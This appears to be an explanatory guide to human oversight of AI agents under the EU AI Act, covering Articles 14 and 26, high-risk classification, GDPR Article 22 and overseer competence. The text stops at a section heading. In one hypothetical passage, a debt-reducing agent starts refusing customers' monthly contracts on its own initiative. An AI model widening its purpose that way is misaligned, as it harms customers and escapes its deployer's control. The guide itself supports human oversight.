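# Staffing human oversight of AI agents that run around the clock under the EU AI Act

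## What the AI Act asks of companies that run AI agents

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a handful of practices, imposes few or no duties for most AI systems, and keeps its most detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk because they can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of those rules bind the companies that develop such systems, but some bind the organisations that use them. *Article 26*, as published online by the European Commission, states in paragraph 2 that these organisations must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

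The sentence is easier to apply in an office where one employee consults one program and then decides than in a company that runs hundreds of AI agents at once, through the night, on work that no employee looks at before it goes out.

### AI agents in the Act

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, without a person approving each step. For example, an agent can open a job application, compare it with the job description, write a rejection letter and send it, whereas a chatbot can draft the letter and leave its user to send it.

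The AI Act does not define "AI agent". According to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on the European Commission's help desk for the Act, there is broad agreement that an agent must be able to take in input from its environment and act on it in ways that may affect that environment. The Commission does not treat agents as a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and usually has some form of interface, which makes the whole an AI system. The Act's existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models therefore apply to agents, including the high-risk rules if an agent counts as high-risk. The Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

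Little has changed since. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, mentions "Agentic AI" in a new list of codes for the technologies that a notified body (an outside organisation that checks AI systems before sale) is competent to assess. It puts no duty on anyone who runs agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, in which companies and civil society groups advise the Commission, discussed agents as one possible subject for its future work. For now, a company that runs many agents has to work from the same Article 26 as a bank that uses a credit-scoring model.

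### Provider and deployer

The Act divides responsibility for an AI system mainly between the provider and the deployer, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity.

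A software company that sells recruitment agents is a provider, and the recruitment firm that uses them is a deployer. A company is a deployer if it uses the system under its own authority, regardless of who owns the software or servers, so a firm that rents its agents by the month is still their deployer. One company can also hold both roles. A firm that builds high-risk agents in-house and runs them under its own name takes on the provider's duties as well, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use.

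### What the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use a system as intended and when they misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

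Those measures can take two forms, and a provider may use either or both. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a cap on how many rejections an agent can send before it has to pause. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a trained recruiter review a sample of rejections each day. This second form involves staffing, because only the deployer can schedule someone to do the review the provider specifies.

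Article 14(4) then lists five things that the system must enable the overseers (the natural persons to whom the deployer assigns oversight) to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In plain words, they must be able:

- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice and deal with faults and unexpected behaviour;
- to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
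- to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools exist for that;
- to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation, or halt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The Act does not define a safe state. For an agent, it can reasonably mean that the agent has stopped and causes no further harm, and that its unfinished actions have been completed, reversed or put on hold.

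All five items are duties of the provider and concern what the product allows an overseer to do. A system can meet all of them and still go unsupervised if the deployer gives the stop button to someone who is asleep or afraid to press it. Article 26 is meant to prevent this.

The Act goes further in one case and sets a minimum number of people. Remote biometric identification systems identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. For recruitment, credit scoring and all other high-risk uses, neither article sets a minimum number of overseers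 per system or per hundred agents.

### What passes between provider and deployer

In the instructions for use, the provider explains to the deployer how to use and oversee the system properly. The European Commission's *Article 13* sets the minimum contents. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy the deployer can expect, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the provider must also describe how the system performs on particular groups of people, which matters to companies that screen job applicants. The instructions must also include the human oversight measures of Article 14, together with the technical aids for interpreting outputs.

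A buyer planning staffing would do well to read the oversight measures first, before signing. Article 13 requires the provider to state the computing power and hardware that the system needs, but not the number of people. If the provider expects someone to watch the agents continuously, or to answer an alert within ten minutes, the oversight measures should say so, but the article does not require the provider to convert that expectation into posts or working hours. A deployer may have to ask for those figures or work them out itself.

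### What the deployer must do

Four paragraphs of Article 26 are relevant here. Paragraph 1 requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system according to the instructions. Paragraph 2 sets out the staffing duty.

Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities "for the purpose of implementing ...". A deployer can therefore choose who carries out a measure, in what shifts and from which office, but the paragraph does not allow it to drop the measure because it is expensive at night. The paragraph also leaves the deployer's other obligations under Union and national law unchanged, including those under employment law, which limits how the firm may fill a night shift.

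Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation based on the instructions and to pass relevant information to the provider. The deployer must also suspend use when it has reason to think the system may present a risk, so someone must have the power to suspend it. Other paragraphs cover input data, logs, and notice to workers and to the people the system helps make decisions about. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined.

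Together, the two articles let the deployer decide the size of its oversight team, subject to whatever the provider has specified. A supervisory authority can review that decision afterwards. Because "necessary" is an objective standard, a deployer that appointed one overseer for a fleet of agents would have to show why one was enough.

### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the original Act, most were due on 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them only days before that date, and there are now two starting points:

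| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, recruitment among them | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, and safety components of products, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation's preamble, the rules were postponed because technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were all late. Lawmakers thought that keeping the original date of August 2026 would have raised compliance costs unjustifiably. The postponement covers deployers as well as providers, because Article 26 is among the postponed provisions. A lighter duty in Article 4, to support the AI literacy of staff, already applies.

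If a type and model of high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to its provider and deployers only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private deployers would be unwise to rely on this exemption for older systems, because agent software changes often, and a vendor that replaces the underlying model or gives its agents new tools may well be making a significant change.

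### Guidelines and standards still to come

Only part of the support that the postponement was meant to allow for has arrived. On 30 January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on high-risk systems during the year. Two items on the fuller list in the EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* bear directly on oversight: guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and guidelines on provider and deployer obligations, including Article 26.

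Neither appears to have come out by late November 2026. On 19 May, the Commission did release draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A February deadline had already passed, as Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves the guidelines on requirements and obligations for "the future". The July amendment expressly requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 but sets no deadline for them. The most recent help for deployers is also a draft, a questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain deployers must complete before use. It is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental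 rights impact assessment*.

The harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems are also mostly unfinished. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a system that conforms to the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, records two missed deadlines for the high-risk standards, in April and August 2025. By October 2026 one had appeared, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the others were still in development.

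The draft standard on human oversight is now prEN 18229-3. An earlier version of prEN 18229-1, listed by the Serbian standards institute ISS, covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The current prEN 18229-1 covers only logging, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework*. The German standards institute DIN published prEN 18229-3 on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

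The table of contents that DIN released with the draft suggests that it was written with fast, busy systems in mind. It has headings for "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", for "Overload and conflict" and for the review of oversight assignments. The draft groups oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review, which are useful categories for agents. However, the ISS entry describes the earlier combined draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, meaning providers, so the new draft will probably affect deployers mostly through better instructions for use. The Commission's guidelines, when they come, will not be binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. A deployer planning for December 2027 therefore has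 to start from the text of the articles.

### A recruitment firm with 200 agents

An invented example shows what those words have to cover. A recruitment firm in an EU country fills posts for client companies. It buys an agent system from a software vendor and runs 200 agents in parallel, day and night, to screen applications, message candidates, book interviews and send rejections. If each agent completes ten of these actions an hour, together they complete 2,000 an hour, or 48,000 a day. All of these figures are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

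The vendor is the provider and the firm is the deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so the firm should expect the staffing duty to apply to it from 2 December 2027.

Article 14(4) lists five abilities an overseer must have, including the ability to decide "in any particular situation" to override the system. At this firm, a new situation arises 2,000 times an hour, so one person trying to look at each would have 1.8 seconds for it. That person would also have no natural pause in which to catch up, because the system is in use all week, day and night.

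Suppose the agents begin to misread a licence requirement at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and reject qualified nurses. All 200 run the same software, so they all make the same mistake. If no employee checks on them until 9 a.m., they will complete 12,000 actions in those six hours, though not all of them will be wrong. The firm can write again to a candidate it rejected by mistake, but it cannot give back an interview slot that has gone to somebody else.

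Article 26(2) requires a company that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not specify whether one of them must be on duty overnight.

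## Working out whether the duty applies to a given agent

The staffing duty in Article 26(2) covers only high-risk AI systems, so a company has to classify its agents before it plans any shifts. Four questions, taken in this order, settle most cases:

1. Does the agent's intended purpose fall under a use listed in Annex III, or is the agent part of a regulated product under Annex I? If neither, the duty does not apply.
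2. If the use is in Annex III, does one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) apply? If so, the duty does not.
3. Was the system on the market before the high-risk rules began to apply, and has its design changed significantly since? An older system generally stays outside the duty until such a change.
4. Did the company itself turn the agent to a high-risk use? If so, it becomes the provider as well, and has to build the means of oversight as well as staff them.

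The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released in May, gives the most detailed help with the first two questions. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

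### The intended purpose

The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Annex III names eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and essential services. The European Commission explains that only the specific uses listed under each area count as high-risk, and that the list is exhaustive. An agent whose use is not listed falls outside Annex III, even if it works in one of the eight areas or can do expensive damage.

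The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but adding oversight does not take a system out of that category. A CV-ranking agent, for example, is still high-risk if a recruiter approves each ranking, because the system's purpose stays the same.

Splitting the work among several agents does not by itself remove the duty. One agent may read applications, another compare them with the job and a third write to the candidates. The European Commission's draft, which expressly mentions agentic systems, treats linked systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A company should therefore classify the whole chain, from the first input to the last action, before it looks at any single agent.

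The Annex I route concerns physical products more than office work. Under this route, an agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Under the European Union's July amendment, software used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that controls a lift's brakes would still be covered, but one that tells tenants how long they will wait for the lift normally would not.

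The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which Article 26 does not apply. If an agent is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine, its operator must consult the EU's machinery regulation instead. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Agents sold for any purpose

Many companies buy a general agent that can do almost any office task. Whether it counts as high-risk depends heavily on how the vendor describes it. Under the European Commission's draft, a system is high-risk if its documents present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

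The vendor's limits on use must be clear, concrete and coherent across all its materials, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. If the terms forbid recruitment but the vendor's website shows the agent sorting CVs, the exclusion fails. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may set a high bar because many vendors mention human resources in their marketing.

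The draft's general principles do not settle whether a company that uses a general agent only to book travel needs trained overseers if the agent is high-risk because of how its vendor advertises it. Read literally, Article 26(2) could require them. In discussing credit scoring, the European Commission limits the compliance assessment of a multi-purpose system to its high-risk purpose. It would be sensible to limit the deployer's duties in the same way, but this is only an inference until the guidelines on Article 26 appear.

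A buyer should keep copies of the vendor's product pages, terms and instructions from when it signed the contract, because they are the evidence of what the agent was for.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A provider may exempt a system from an Annex III classification if the system is intended only for one of these tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
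- improving the result of work a person has already completed, such as polishing the wording of a text;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

Meeting one of the four conditions is enough, but the European Commission interprets them narrowly because the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Scoring or ranking applications goes beyond a procedural task, as does labelling documents as more or less useful to the decision-maker. Making a specific recommendation on a case goes beyond preparation.

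Few agents that act on their own conclusions will qualify for the exception. Even a component with a modest task loses it if the component belongs to a larger system that materially influences decisions about individuals. One passage of the draft could be read as excluding every part of an interconnected agent system from the exception, whatever the system is for. Another passage excludes only linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose, and still allows an exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable. The narrower reading is more convincing, since under the broader one a harmless filing tool would become high-risk simply because of the software around it.

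A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exception. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of a natural person. An AI system always involves automated processing, so the provider has to determine whether the system uses personal data and is meant to evaluate someone's work performance, finances, reliability, behaviour or the like. Predicting who will do a job well is profiling, but grouping people by age or height may not be.

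The rule is strict because the exceptions exist for systems without a significant risk of harm, and the Act presumes such a risk wherever a listed system profiles people. The rule protects everyone the system evaluates, including staff. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions, which could qualify as a pattern detector unless it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

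The provider decides whether to claim an exception. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. If the claim is sound, Article 26 does not bind the deployer. If the claim is wrong, the deployer may have been running a high-risk system with nobody assigned to oversee it. The deployer should therefore check the register and ask the provider for the written assessment.

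### Systems already on the market

The third question is whether the agent is covered by Article 111(2), which exempts older systems. The cut-off for Annex III uses is 2 December 2027. According to the preamble of the EU's amending regulation, what counts is when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the market. A firm that buys its copy in 2029 may therefore still be exempt, as long as the design has not changed.

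That condition is easier to apply to a machine with a model number than to an agent, which a vendor may update many times under the same product name. The deployer may also change the agent, for instance by giving it access to another database. Even if no single change looks significant, the agent may behave quite differently after a year.

The Act's test for a "significant change" does not fit systems sold before the rules applied well. The preamble to the original Act equates the term with a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. These older systems will usually have had no such assessment under the Act, so there is no list of planned changes to compare an update against.

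Switching to a model that makes different decisions about the same applicants would be hard to call an insignificant change, while correcting a spelling mistake in the interface plainly is one. To judge the changes in between, a deployer needs a record of the version it was running on 1 December 2027 and of every later change. Few will have one unless their contract requires the vendor to announce updates.

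### When the deployer becomes the provider

A deployer takes on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1) if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or makes a substantial modification to one. Article 25(1)(c), which matters most for general agents, covers a company that turns a system not previously classified as high-risk into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose.

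The provision refers to a change of purpose and does not mention code. A company that instructs a general office agent to rank job applicants may therefore fall under it without writing any software. How much configuration it takes is still uncertain, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

As a deployer, the company would have assigned people to use the controls that the vendor supplied, but as the provider it has to ensure that those controls exist, because even well-trained overseers cannot make up for a missing stop function. It must design the system to meet Article 14, write the instructions for use and complete the conformity assessment.

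Under the European Union's amendment, the original provider must supply the new provider with sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

The vendor's wording therefore determines whether the vendor or the customer is the provider. If the vendor markets its agent for every use, recruitment included, the agent is already high-risk under the draft, and a customer who uses it to recruit remains a deployer. If the vendor clearly and consistently excludes recruitment, the same customer becomes the provider and has no right to the vendor's help. A company should find out which position it is in before it gives a general agent any Annex III task. If the vendor's documents conflict, it should get a written answer.

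### Recruitment agents

The firm with 200 agents is the simplest case. Annex III lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The firm's agents do both, then act on the result. They also use personal data to assess applicants' suitability, which is profiling, so no exception is available.

Some of the tasks would be exempt if they stood alone. The European Commission's examples include a tool that schedules interviews, one that acknowledges applications, and one that checks a professional accreditation against an official register and leaves any problem to staff. The last resembles the licence check that went wrong at 3 a.m., except that the firm's agents themselves rejected the nurses.

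The firm could set aside 40 of its 200 agents only to book interviews for candidates whom the other agents or a recruiter had already selected. If these 40 were separable from the rest and sent nothing back that affected selection, they might qualify for the exemption. At the assumed ten actions per agent per hour, that would remove 400 of the fleet's 2,000 hourly actions from the scope of Article 26. The firm would have to keep the two groups apart in practice and be able to prove it. In this example, the firm leaves the fleet as it is, so all 200 agents count as high-risk.

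### A coding agent

A software company that runs agents overnight to find and repair faults in its own programs is not subject to the staffing duty in Article 26(2), because writing software is not a listed use. This is true even though an agent that deletes a customer database may cause more loss than one that sends a mistaken rejection letter. The company still has good commercial reasons to supervise its agents.

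The answer changes if the company gives the system a second purpose. Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so an agent that repairs code and scores the programmers who wrote it would be high-risk. If the vendor had sold the agent only as a programming tool, the company would probably have become its provider too. If the agents write a program that screens CVs, that program may be high-risk, but writing it does not make the coding agent high-risk.

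### A customer-service agent that begins to assess credit

A telephone company uses an agent to answer billing questions, and the vendor has clearly excluded high-risk uses. At first the agent explains the terms in an application for a monthly contract. The European Commission places this support outside the credit-scoring category, even if the agent tells applicants how particular answers may affect their chances, as long as it takes no part in assessing them.

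The company then connects the agent to customers' payment histories and lets it decide who may pay monthly. This use falls under Annex III because the agent now evaluates people's ability and willingness to pay, and the Act's preamble lists telecommunications as an essential service. The exceptions don't apply because the agent profiles people. Since the company changed the agent's purpose, it becomes the provider and has no right to the vendor's assistance. If it makes the change in 2028, it is also unlikely to be able to rely on the exemption for older systems, because the agent was not a high-risk system before the cut-off date.

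The draft excludes systems mainly intended to detect financial fraud, those that assess only companies, and those used solely for credit it classes as non-essential, such as travel loans.

The case is harder when an agent starts to do this unasked. An agent told to reduce unpaid bills, for example, and given access to customer records might begin to refuse monthly contracts to people who have paid late. Article 25 refers to a party that modifies the purpose, which suggests a decision by the company. But once the company knows what the agent is doing and lets it continue, the claim that it made no such decision becomes hard to defend. The practical answer is to withhold records the agent does not need, regularly compare what it does with its written purpose, and repeat the classification when the two differ.

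### What binds deployers of other agents

The duty to support AI literacy still applies to agents outside the high-risk category, and the European Union's amending regulation confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. For agents that make decisions about people, the most important provision is Article 22 of the GDPR. It already applies to all systems, whether or not they are high-risk, so the recruitment firm cannot wait until December 2027 to comply with it.

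Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble cites online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, so it needs someone available to handle these requests.

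A decision is "solely" automated if no person is meaningfully involved. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. Suppose a tenth of the recruitment firm's 2,000 hourly actions are rejections. A single recruiter who had to approve all 200 would have 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read an application.

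Adding a person at the end of the process may also achieve little if that person simply follows the machine's output. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a third party drew strongly on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to each individual decision, whereas oversight under Article 26(2) of the AI Act concerns the system and can include reviewing a sample of its output. If a recruiter checks one rejection in twenty, the other nineteen remain fully automated, and the firm needs a legal ground and a working route of appeal for each of them.

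In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued guidance on AI agents and data protection. It does not bind authorities in other member states, but it is worth reading there because they also apply the GDPR. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 of the GDPR, so a deployer should check which text is in force when it designs its reviews.

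## Choosing and training the people who oversee

A company that has classified its agents as high-risk must next find people who can oversee them. Two provisions of the AI Act concern what those people know. Article 4 already applies and covers everyone who works with AI systems on a company's behalf. Article 26(2) sets stricter requirements, but only for people who oversee high-risk systems. In July 2026 lawmakers relaxed Article 4 but not Article 26(2), so a company that plans its training around Article 4 will fall further short of Article 26(2) than before.

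### Article 4 before and after the amendment

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's web page *Article 4 AI literacy* has the original wording. The new wording took effect when the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Provision | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Article 4, original | "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" |
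| Article 4, amended | "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Article 26(2) | "assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" |

Both versions of Article 4 cover staff and "other persons" who operate or use AI systems for the company. Both also require the company to consider what these people already know, the context of use, and the people on whom it will use the system. The earlier version required the company to do its best to bring its staff to a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new version requires the company to help them learn, and adds that it need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

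Recital 8 of the amending regulation gives the reasons. Companies and other stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every type of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it burdened smaller firms in particular. The recital still calls AI literacy a strategic priority, regardless of what the law requires. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

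None of these reasons concerns overseers. In 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the literacy duty from companies to itself and the member states, but said that deployers of high-risk systems would keep their training obligations. Unlike the proposal, the final law left companies with a softer version of the literacy duty. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) concludes that the amendment did not change the high-risk obligations.

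### Whether a literacy course is enough

Recital 91 of the Act gives some support to the idea that the half-day course a deployer gives all its staff is enough for overseers. As quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, it expects overseers to have "the necessary competence, in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority". The German engineering association VDE goes further in its overview of deployers' duties, explaining the competence in Article 26(2) as competence "according to Art. 4".

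The amendment has made it hard to argue that Article 4 defines an overseer's competence, because the article no longer sets a level that any individual must reach. If it did define competence, a deployer could appoint someone who had learned nothing, as long as it had offered to teach them, and the words "who have the necessary competence" would be pointless. Recital 91 does call for an adequate level of literacy, but its phrase "in particular" makes literacy one part of competence and leaves room for others. Cabral (2025), a legal researcher at the University of Minho, argued before the amendment that an overseer needs specialised knowledge of the system, while other staff need only a more general understanding.

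Article 14(4), which lists what a system must enable its overseers to do, also supports the stricter view. A general course can explain automation bias, but it cannot teach a recruiter how to halt a particular vendor's agents or which job applications those agents tend to misread. Even under the old Article 4, the European Commission advised that simply asking staff to read the instructions for use might be "ineffective and insufficient".

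The name of the company's course does not matter. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, suggests a programme that ends with a role-specific stage. A firm that uses this stage for practice on its own agents may well meet the training part of Article 26(2). The article requires only "necessary" training, so someone who oversees a scoring tool with ten cases a week may need a day's training rather than a month's.

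Article 26(2) requires competence as well as training, and neither can replace the other. A recruiter with twenty years' experience can judge nursing applications but still needs training on the agents. The vendor's course teaches people about the agents, but someone who has just completed it may not know what makes a good nurse.

Cabral points out that the Act allows fines for breaching Article 26 but sets none for breaching Article 4, although member states may add one. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that poor AI literacy may still count as a breach of a company's duty of care, particularly if someone suffers harm, and recommends keeping good records of all training.

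### A competence profile

The Act contains no job description for an overseer, but Article 14(4) and recital 91 together supply most of one. For the recruitment firm with 200 agents, it could look like this:

| Area | What the overseer must know | How the firm can check |
|---|---|---|
| The task | What each job requires, which qualifications count, what discrimination law forbids | The overseer screens applications unaided and mostly agrees with senior recruiters |
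| The agents' limits and tools | Expected accuracy, known weaknesses, groups of applicants for whom results are worse, every action an agent can take without approval | The overseer explains past errors and says what the agents could have done next |
| Automation bias | Why attention falls when a system is usually right, and which habits counter this | The overseer finds errors in output that looks convincing |
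| Intervention | How to reverse a rejection, pause one agent or halt all 200, and what then happens to unfinished actions | The overseer does each of these on a test copy |

Overseers need to know the field the agents work in, a requirement firms may be tempted to neglect because an IT technician can read a dashboard and press a stop button. When the agents began rejecting qualified nurses at 3 a.m., each rejection letter would have looked normal to anyone who didn't know the licence rules. A recruiter who didn't know the agents' tools might correct the rejections but overlook the interview slots the agents had already given away.

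Velasco and colleagues propose a similar scheme for all employers, with three cumulative tiers of AI literacy: one for everybody, one for people who use AI in their work, and one for those who operate or oversee high-risk systems. The oversight tier includes recognising malfunctions and gradual changes in a system's behaviour, detecting bias, and knowing when and how to override the system. Employers would have to document an assessment of each overseer's competence and review it at least once a year, or whenever the system changes. The proposal comes from a think tank and isn't binding, but a deployer that followed it would have documentation to show an authority.

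### The four conditions of effective oversight

Even a person who fits this profile may oversee badly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw on computer science, psychology, law and philosophy to define when oversight works. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions:

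- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only the appearance of power.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who is severely short of sleep may be unable to, as may someone whose work is so dull that their mind wanders.
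- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions and overturns high rankings of applicants of colour fails this condition, however skilled they are.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. Effective oversight therefore means moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Before blaming an overseer for a missed error, a firm should ask whether that person had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it.

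The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in a drone oversight experiment that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash. Training may therefore help overseers less if they believe they cannot change anything.

Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer who lacks competence unlikely to meet the four conditions, though competence is not itself one of them. The wording of Article 26(2) fits three of the conditions fairly well. Authority contributes to causal power, competence and training contribute to epistemic access, and support, such as enough time and rest, contributes to self-control. Article 26(2) has no requirement corresponding to the fourth condition, fitting intentions, so a deployer can follow its wording closely and still appoint someone with good reason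 not to intervene.

Sterz and colleagues give a recruitment example in which a manager has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. The two roles conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable. Paying overseers at the recruitment firm a bonus for each post filled would make the conflict worse, because they would lose money whenever they halted the agents. The firm should pay them in some other way.

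Having to explain decisions tends to make people more careful, but an overseer who must write a report after each override may stop overriding. The firm could also ask for a short explanation of some accepted decisions, so that agreeing with the agents is not always less work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have good intentions, although no design can stop somebody determined to do the job badly.

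### Who can be an overseer

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to natural persons. A second AI system can help the overseer check the first, but it cannot be the overseer. Assigning oversight to "the compliance department" or contracting it to an outsourcing company is also not enough, because particular people must have the competence, training and authority.

Overseers may also be tempted to have AI do their work. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (McClune, 2026) cites a news report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for doing this. A firm should tell its overseers which AI tools they may use, and for what.

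The Act does not require overseers to be employees. Article 4, on AI literacy, expressly covers other people acting on a company's behalf, and the Data Protection Report (2025), a law blog, reports the Commission's view that these can be contractors, service providers or clients. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, gives the example of an outside call centre whose staff need training because they operate a company's AI tool for sorting calls. Both sources deal with literacy, but Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and nothing in Article 26 suggests a narrower rule for overseers. A deployer that uses contractors is still responsible for meeting the oversight duty, so it should test them as it tests its own staff.

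The Act does not exclude the vendor's employees from overseeing the agents. They probably know the agents better than anyone at the recruitment firm, but they may know little about hiring nurses. They also have a conflict of interest, because a deployer that suspends a risky system under Article 26(5) must inform the market surveillance authority, and a vendor's employee in this post would have to report their own employer's product. The firm would be wiser to use the vendor's staff as technical support and let somebody else decide whether to stop the agents.

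The Act also leaves open whether the deployer must name each overseer or may rely on a pool. Article 26(2) uses the plural "persons", so a pool seems permissible if every member qualifies. But if thirty recruiters share an inbox for alerts and each assumes another will answer, the firm has not really assigned oversight to anyone. A list of qualified people, with a rota showing who is responsible each hour, avoids this problem and makes it much easier to prove that each person had the necessary training.

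The Act does not settle whether members of a team may combine their knowledge, with one person understanding recruitment and another the agents. This may work well during the day, but someone alone on duty at night needs to know enough about both to recognise a serious error and stop it.

### Experiments on warnings and training

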